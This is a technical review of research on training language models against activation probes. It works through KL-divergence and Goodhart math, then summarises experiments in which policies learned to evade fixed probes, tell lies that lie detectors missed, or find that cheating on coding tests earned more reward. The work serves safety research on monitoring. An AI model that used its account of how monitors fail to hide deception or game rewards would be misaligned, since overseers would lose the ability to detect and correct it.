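For evasion through text, KL divergence roughly measures how far training has moved the policy from the original model. It is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts x that the trained policy π writes, where π₀ is the original model, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. At a divergence of 2.5 nats, a typical output is about 12 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original.

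Best-of-n selection is the easiest case to calculate. The developer draws n outputs from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the rank of an output's score among all possible outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore

KL = E[log(n uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

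because the average of log u under this density is −1/n. For n = 32 the result is 2.5 nats, and for n = 256 it is 4.5.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this widely used formula is only an upper bound. A model with two equally likely outputs can move at most log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n is. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for long answers but not for a bare "yes" or "no".

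Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from the original than best-of-256 can. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so a policy that diverges by an average of 0.02 nats per token is 10 nats from the original after 500 tokens. To reach the same divergence by selection, a developer would have to choose the best of about 60,000 outputs.

### When the score is true value plus error

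A simple model shows how much of a rise in score could reflect a rise in true value. Suppose an output's score U is the sum of its true value V and an error X, where V and X are independent standard normal variables. Given two random outputs, the one with the higher score also has the higher true value 75% of the time.

U has a standard deviation of √2, and the largest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.07. Best-of-32 therefore raises the score by about 2.07 × 1.41 = 2.93. Since V and X contribute equally to the variation in U, each contributes half of the rise.

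| Outputs to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in score | Rise in true value | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A noisier probe does worse. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, best-of-32 raises the score by 4.6, but only a fifth of that is true value. In general the real share is

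variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X)

Training with a KL penalty has a similar effect. With penalty weight β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales. In the normal example with equal variances, this raises V and X by 1/β each on average, at a KL divergence of 1/β² nats from the original policy. At 2.5 nats the score rises by 3.16, slightly more than with best-of-32, and half of the rise is again error.

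So in this model, weakening the penalty makes the score overstate the policy's true value by more, but the true value still rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for scores with a continuous distribution, provided that V has no upper limit, the error is independent of V, and very large values of either are sufficiently rare.

### Rare but very large errors

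The policy can get a large average score from a very small share of its outputs if the error is instead heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy raises the probability of errors above t to 10/t and leaves everything else in the original proportions. Errors above t average 1.5t, so they add about (10/t) × 1.5t = 15 to the average score, whatever t is.

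| Threshold t | Original share of errors above t | New share | Rise in average score | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | About 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | About 15 | 0.0003 |

None of this rise is an increase in true value, because V is independent of the errors that the policy favours. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the rise either. Even at 100 points of reward per nat, the penalty for the policy in the last row would be 0.03 points, compared with a gain of 15.

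The divergence falls as t grows because it is roughly the new share, 10/t, times the logarithm of how much more common the policy has made these errors. With the 1/t³ tail, that logarithm grows much more slowly than t. If the error were normally distributed, the logarithm would grow like t²/2, and the divergence would rise with t instead of approaching zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. They also show that choosing only outputs above a score threshold fails in a similar way if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen outputs falls back to its starting level.

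They don't claim that training would necessarily find such a policy. They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are language models trained to predict human preferences. Both models' scores looked roughly normally distributed on the most relevant samples, though one was ambiguous on random strings of tokens. They did not test activation probes. If activations have length at most R, a linear probe with weights w and bias b can score at most R‖w‖ + |b|. This rules out the extreme case of unlimited scores, but large errors that are easy to reach could still dominate the reward.

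Light tails don't guarantee that true value keeps rising either, because the error may depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true value V is standard normal and the error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of V. Yet nearly all outputs that score above 6 have V in that range and a large error, since a true value of 6 is far rarer than an error of 5 or more. As the selected scores rise, the average of V approaches only 1, because among the noisy outputs, those with V close to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues instead give this limit as zero.

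Probe errors could easily have this structure. If a truth probe's errors vary most on vague or oddly worded answers, those answers may get its highest scores instead of the most truthful ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why optimising against real reward models eventually lowers quality even though the scores appear to have light tails.

### Why a low error rate sets no limit

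Training can concentrate the policy's outputs on the cases that the probe misjudges, however rare they are in ordinary tests. If the original model writes a certain kind of misjudged answer with probability ε, a policy that writes only that kind can have a KL divergence from the original of only log(1/ε) nats. For a kind that makes up 0.1% of the original model's outputs, that is 6.9 nats. At 10 nats, the policy could write only answers of a kind that the original model wrote once in 22,000 attempts.

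Ordinary test sets are too small to find such gaps. A developer who checks 1,000 outputs and finds no errors can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Ruling out a gap of 1 in 22,000 would take about 66,000 labelled outputs without an error. Each coding run by Wong and colleagues generated 102,400 outputs, enough to encounter a gap of that size about five times. A policy can also approach a rarer gap gradually if each change in wording along the way scores a little better than the last.

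Whether a monitor's errors follow a pattern can matter more than how common they are, because a policy can't lower its chance of being caught cheating by changing its wording if the errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. These matched or outperformed a real probe and a language-model judge of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving performance.

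The rewards in that experiment show what a pattern is worth. Code that passed the tests, honestly or not, earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the monitor's penalty was 3. Wong and colleagues assume that honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. With the simulated 90% monitor, cheating then earns an average of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

and an honest attempt earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

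Cheating becomes the better choice if the chance of detection falls below 75%. A policy that found a wording with a 50% chance of detection would earn 2.0 by cheating.

The same calculation works for the deception probe they used, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on held-out coding answers.

| Monitor | Cheating flagged | Other answers flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
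|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 3.11 | 1.53 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Cheating earned more reward than honesty at all three of the probe's thresholds, even before the policy had learned to evade the probe. At the loose threshold, the probe caught almost as much cheating as the simulated monitor, but it also penalised so many other answers that honesty earned even less. These figures leave out how likely the policy is to discover the cheat, so we can't use them to predict whether a given run will go wrong. They do show that cheating can earn more reward than honesty even when the probe has a respectable AUROC.

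### What a developer could measure before training

The most useful test would check the outputs the probe scores highest instead of measuring its average accuracy. The developer could draw 256 outputs from the original model for each of 200 prompts, score all of them, and find the highest-scoring output among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Scoring takes little compute, and at most five outputs per prompt need an independent label, or 1,000 in all. Plotting true quality against log n − (n − 1)/n would then show how quality changes as selection by the probe gets stronger, up to 4.5 nats of KL divergence from the original model.

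In the normal example, true quality rises in proportion to the score. If quality flattens or falls while the score keeps rising, the errors are probably heavy-tailed or concentrated in poor answers. Some prompts should push the model towards the unwanted behaviour, because a model that rarely lies under ordinary sampling will provide few examples of lies that score well.

*Features as Rewards* includes a test much like this one. For each factual error, its probes chose among up to 256 corrections written by the original model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the chosen ones. The share of successful corrections kept rising up to 256 samples, where it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when the original model graded its own corrections in words. This is good evidence against a serious flaw within that range. However, the selection pressure was somewhat below 4.5 nats, because the method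 first took a majority vote on whether to correct or only retract the claim, then chose only among the outputs that agreed with the vote. Gemini also supplied the labels used to fit the probes, so any consistent mistake it made would not show up in the results, though the researchers audited its labels by hand.

Sampling can't reach the rarest outputs, so a developer could also search for them directly. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find token sequences that a reward model would score highly, then calculated how far a policy would have to diverge from the original model to use them. If the original model writes a sequence with probability q, a policy that uses it for a small share α of its outputs has a KL divergence from the original of about α log(α/q) nats. Their best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise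 the average reward by only about 0.02, too little to make it worth using. A fluent sentence with an equally inflated score would be a real cause for concern, because a policy could use it with far less divergence.

These tests leave the model's weights unchanged, so they don't measure whether a policy could learn to evade the probe by changing its activations. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the developer could take a fixed set of dishonest answers and briefly train a spare copy of the model to raise their probe scores by backpropagation, while heavily penalizing any change in its output probabilities. If the scores rose quickly, the probe would be easy to evade this way. This would be a pessimistic estimate, because ordinary reinforcement learning pushes on the activations less directly. If the probe reads a reference copy's activations instead, the developer can skip this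 test and spend the effort on labelling high-scoring text.

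## What happened when models were trained on probe scores

AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train a model on readings of its own activations. A 2025 post by Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Most Forbidden Technique*, gave the practice its best-known name. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* attributes to him the view that developers should never train on interpretability signals (readings of what happens inside a model), because the model may learn to evade auditors' tools without behaving any better.

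Several groups have trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on probe scores. Some models became more honest and others learned to evade the probe, depending largely on how the score was used in training.

### The dispute over training on internals

Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, defends research on the technique without claiming that developers should use it on frontier models. He argues that all training optimises a proxy for the behaviour developers want. By current convention, developers may optimise a model's outputs but not its written reasoning, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid optimising its activations. He adds that using activations might even make some goals easier to specify, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching.

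The objection he takes most seriously is that auditors need interpretability as a test set, and training on it would spoil it. He doubts this test set is worth much yet, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

Comments under his post make the objection more specific. If a developer trains on behaviour and the bad behaviour disappears, an auditor can still check the model's reasoning, and then its activations, which are closer to the cause. If the developer has also trained on the activations, finding no problem there could mean that the model has improved or that the problem remains but is now hidden, and the auditor has nothing closer to the cause left to check. One reply argues that interpretability isn't a single tool, so non-linear probes, or probes for other concepts, might still work when a linear probe fails.

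*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a later post from 2026, adopts Daniel Kokotajlo's rule that developers may train on an imperfect measure of alignment if they hold back other measures that are unlikely to fail along with it. It is difficult to know which measures will fail together, since two probes on the same model may miss the same things. The post also argues that probes are a safer training target than monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A developer can hold back probes fitted on other data or other layers, or fit new ones after training. But if training removes a computation from the written reasoning, no monitor of that reasoning will find it.

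Nanda also made two testable predictions. He expected that refitting the probe regularly during training would work better than keeping it fixed, but would also do more damage, because it would push the model towards representations that no probe can easily read. He thought a developer who had trained against a fixed probe could probably just fit another.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

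Goodfire, an interpretability company that has drawn much of the criticism, published the most favourable result in February 2026. In *Features as Rewards*, the company used 360 steps of reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors. The main reward came from probes on a reference copy of the model. The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (unsupported factual claims) than the original model.

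That system combines the trained model with two further probes, which flag suspicious claims in each answer. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 attempts at a retraction or correction, and the reward probes help to pick the best. Goodfire divides the 58 points as follows.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors without any help | 10 |
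| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the errors that the probes flagged | 13 |

The policy itself accounted for only 10 points of the reduction. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring probes and its own corrections inserted into its answers, so roughly half of the headline figure needed no training.

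Even the 10 points were a side effect, because the reward scored only the corrections, which the model wrote in a separate context, and not the original answers. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward probes, the corrections should have gotten worse first. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a growing share of them successful over roughly the first 300 steps, which is the best evidence that the reward kept tracking their actual quality. Still, the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and of those the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

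A model can lower its error count by making fewer claims, so Goodfire also checked whether the trained policy did this. It averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original. With corrections inserted, the average fell about 7%, to 59.1, so a little of the 35-point gain may come from making fewer claims. Scores changed by a point or less on nine of ten standard benchmarks and fell by two points on the tenth, MMLU.

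In a blind test on 1,000 pairs of answers, without inserted corrections, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, a result consistent with chance. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the policy's style hadn't worsened. But Gemini was told to weigh accuracy, and the test didn't detect the policy's 10% reduction in hallucinations, so it could also have missed a subtle decline in style.

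Goodfire then ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations instead of the copy's. In a single run, selecting the best of 32 corrections worked equally well with either set of activations. Training apparently hadn't changed the policy's activations in a way that misled the probes.

The method is appealing because it costs less. Scoring the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800 in computing, while Goodfire estimates that scoring them using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

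### Training against fixed and updated harmfulness probes

In September 2026, researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested the more aggressive design, backpropagating a penalty through the probe instead of using its score as a reinforcement-learning reward (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*).

The experiments required models that complied with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B, with its refusals disabled by removing the direction responsible for them from its activations. The other was Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation. Harmfulness was measured with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request.

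With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every probe design. For the linear probe, the penalty fell because harmful and harmless activations moved together along −w until both lay on the harmless side of the boundary. The two groups stayed separable throughout. This is the same uniform shift as in the eight-request example, but caused by training instead of a change of style. The objective did not reward harmful answers. They presumably persisted because moving every activation was a smaller change than learning to answer differently.

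When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. Average performance on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following stayed close to its original level. By the end of training, the linear probes pointed up to 90 degrees away from their original directions.

When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama wrote that a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they changed the subject, gave answers with no usable instructions, or produced disrupted text. Disrupted text made up a large share of the responses, particularly from Mistral.

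The penalty only requires activations to leave the harmful side of the boundary, and gibberish can do that as well as a refusal can. StrongREJECT also gives gibberish a good score, because it doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request, and the performance tests contain no harmful requests that would reveal the problem. Harmfulness did fall, but part of the drop comes from models that no longer answer coherently.

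The improvement survived some attacks. Removing the refusal direction from standard Llama 3 8B raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, while the same procedure changed the probe-trained models' harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07. This test was easy for the probe-trained models because they rarely refuse and so had little refusal behaviour to remove. The researchers also caution that none of their attacks targeted the probe training itself.

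### Honesty, and whether new probes still work

The honesty experiment had a cleaner result. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes fitted on answers a model gave when following an instruction to lie. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs.

| Detector, updated during training | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
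| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe per layer | 0.63 |
| Several non-linear probes per layer | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes per layer | 0.75 |

With several probes, the model is penalized whenever any of them fires, so its activations can shift in fewer directions without being detected. Its answers stayed coherent and improved in sensible ways, such as challenging a false premise or admitting something the original model had concealed. MASK's prompts also differ from those used to fit the probes, so the honesty carried over to new situations.

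With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between the best and worst detectors could be due to chance. The researchers also picked the training checkpoint with the highest MASK score, which inflates the results somewhat. Sampling error and checkpoint selection are probably too small to explain a gain of 0.16 to 0.28.

The researchers then fitted new linear probes on the trained models. For harmfulness, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original models. The researchers conclude that training against probes needn't destroy a developer's ability to monitor the model.

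That conclusion goes slightly beyond the test. The new probes used labelled texts from the same collections as the training probes, so the result shows only that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless text they didn't write, not that a probe would catch the harmful answers they still give. On MASK, where the honesty gains occurred, a probe fitted on the instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after.

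The researchers also ran a new probe on a harmless dessert recipe that the trained Llama had written in reply to a harmful request. The probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe could equally be reacting to trigger words, an effect that Wang and colleagues described.

One of Nanda's two predictions has held up so far. Updating the probe worked much better than keeping it fixed and caused little of the damage he feared, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch at every step. He was also right that a developer can fit another probe after training against a fixed one. New probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 after training against a fixed linear probe. But the harmfulness runs lasted only 50 steps and the honesty runs 30, with 16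 prompts per step, which is too short to rule out the damage he feared continued refitting would eventually cause.

### Letting a probe choose between answers

A gentler approach is to use the probe only to select training examples. Papadatos and Freedman did this in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They added a linear probe for sycophancy to a method that picks the best of several answers, and sycophancy fell, according to Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025).

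In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared selection with a backpropagated penalty on Gemma 3 1B. For selection they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair over the other. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and they paired the replies that the probe scored least and most toxic. For comparison, they also chose pairs using an ordinary text classifier.

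| Who chose the pairs | Toxic replies | AUROC of probes fitted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original model) | 23% | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.992 |

Unexpectedly, toxicity was harder to detect after training on the text classifier's choices than after training on the probe's choices. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO favors preserving the features the probe uses, because the model must distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. I find no mechanism for this in their setup, because the probe was used only before training began, and the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies.

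Chance is a simpler explanation, because each condition had one training run, and a model that rarely writes toxic replies produces few positive examples for fitting or testing a probe.

The toxicity rates are also uncertain because they come from only 100 prompts. The three trained models are statistically indistinguishable, and even the fall from 23% to 14% is less than two standard errors if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples.

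The backpropagated penalty barely reduced toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. In a side experiment that used ten probes in turn, making the penalty a thousand times heavier lowered toxicity only from 37% to 34%.

The design probably explains this. The penalty applied to the model's activations on a fixed set of toxic comments it was learning to imitate, so the model could lower the penalty only by representing toxic text differently, not by writing something milder. The training probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, and Wehner and Fritz think the scores mostly shifted down together, as scores did for the fixed probe in the Zurich and Tübingen experiment.

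### When a lie detector in the labels produced honesty

Cundy and Gleave provide the most systematic evidence on when training on probe scores works. They imagined a developer whose cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless a lie detector flags the lie. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted on 5% of a dataset of 65,000 conversations. Each conversation had a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one deceptive answer, an app's assistant told an executive that an incident in its own log had not happened.

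An uncaught lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. Simulated labellers chose between the two answers with probability

P(lie preferred) = e^(value of lie) / (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth))

The labelers therefore preferred an uncaught lie to the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report that the labelers preferred a caught lie to the truth 5% of the time, but their formula gives 12%. The detector was not used after this step. The model was trained on the resulting preferences, either directly through DPO or through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that used a reward model trained to predict those preferences.

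| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Lies told by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change was abrupt. Once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. If the detector catches a share p of lies regardless of wording, the average lie is worth

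2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies, so honesty should have been a much better choice against a detector that catches 57%. The policy earned more than honesty would have by finding lies that the detector caught much less often than average. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the deceptive policies almost always escaped the detector used in their training.

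Changing the threshold was enough to change the outcome. The probe caught about 68% of lies when the threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it allowed them on 1%. The threshold mattered because the labels used the probe's yes-or-no decision instead of its score.

At the 68% setting, deception depended on the KL penalty. With a strong penalty it fell close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed the same stilted template. At the 91% setting, the penalty mattered much less, apparently because the detector missed so few lies that the reward model never learned to score them highly. However, deception generally increased when Cundy and Gleave substituted a more accurate reward model.

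DPO gave lower rates of deception because the model never tries out its own answers during training, so it gets no feedback on which of its lies succeed. A policy that lied exactly as often as the labellers preferred lies would lie 17% of the time with a detector that catches 82% of lies, or 23% of the time with the formula's value for caught lies. The observed rate was 15%, so the model may have learned roughly how often the labellers preferred lies without learning how to lie undetected.

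Many of the deceptive GRPO policies' lies scored below the threshold but still well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms.

### Route, pressure and model size

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | How the score entered training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Features as Rewards* | 12 billion | Reinforcement-learning reward, read from a reference copy | Better corrections and no clear gaming |
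| *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, fixed probe | 7 and 8 billion | Backpropagated penalty | Evasion |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, updated probe | 7 to 14 billion | Backpropagated penalty | Less harm, often through disrupted text, and more honesty |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | 1 billion | Choice of training pairs | Probably less toxicity |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | 1 billion | Backpropagated penalty on fixed text | No clear effect |
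| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | 8 billion | Labels on training pairs | Mostly honest |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | 8 billion | Labels used to train a reward model | Honest or deceptive, depending on the detector and KL penalty |

The clearest cases of evasion through activations occurred when the gradient passed through a fixed probe. When the probe only scored or labelled text, the policy could still evade it through wording, and did so when lying earned more reward and training explored enough. There was less incentive for Goodfire's policy to do this because it could earn reward honestly. As *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* points out, a model can easily learn to state facts it knows and admit ignorance otherwise.

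*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) tested the opposite case, rewarding harmful answers that escaped the probe and giving no reward for harmless ones. According to the same post, probes that score individual tokens were vulnerable, while probes that use the highest token score or an attention mechanism were robust. When the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so training had changed the activations as well as the wording.

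According to the post, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that strong enough KL and detector penalties made honest policies much more likely in all four models it studied.

Results on coding problems are less consistent. The post describes what appears to be an earlier version of the experiment by Wong and colleagues. In that version, a probe penalty eliminated cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. The probe outperformed a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, whereas in the later paper the simulated monitors did at least as well as the probe. A minority of the earlier runs showed signs of evasion.

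Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and they expect larger models to have opposing effects. Lie detectors work better on larger models, but a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker KL penalties, which would remove one of the conditions that kept these policies honest.
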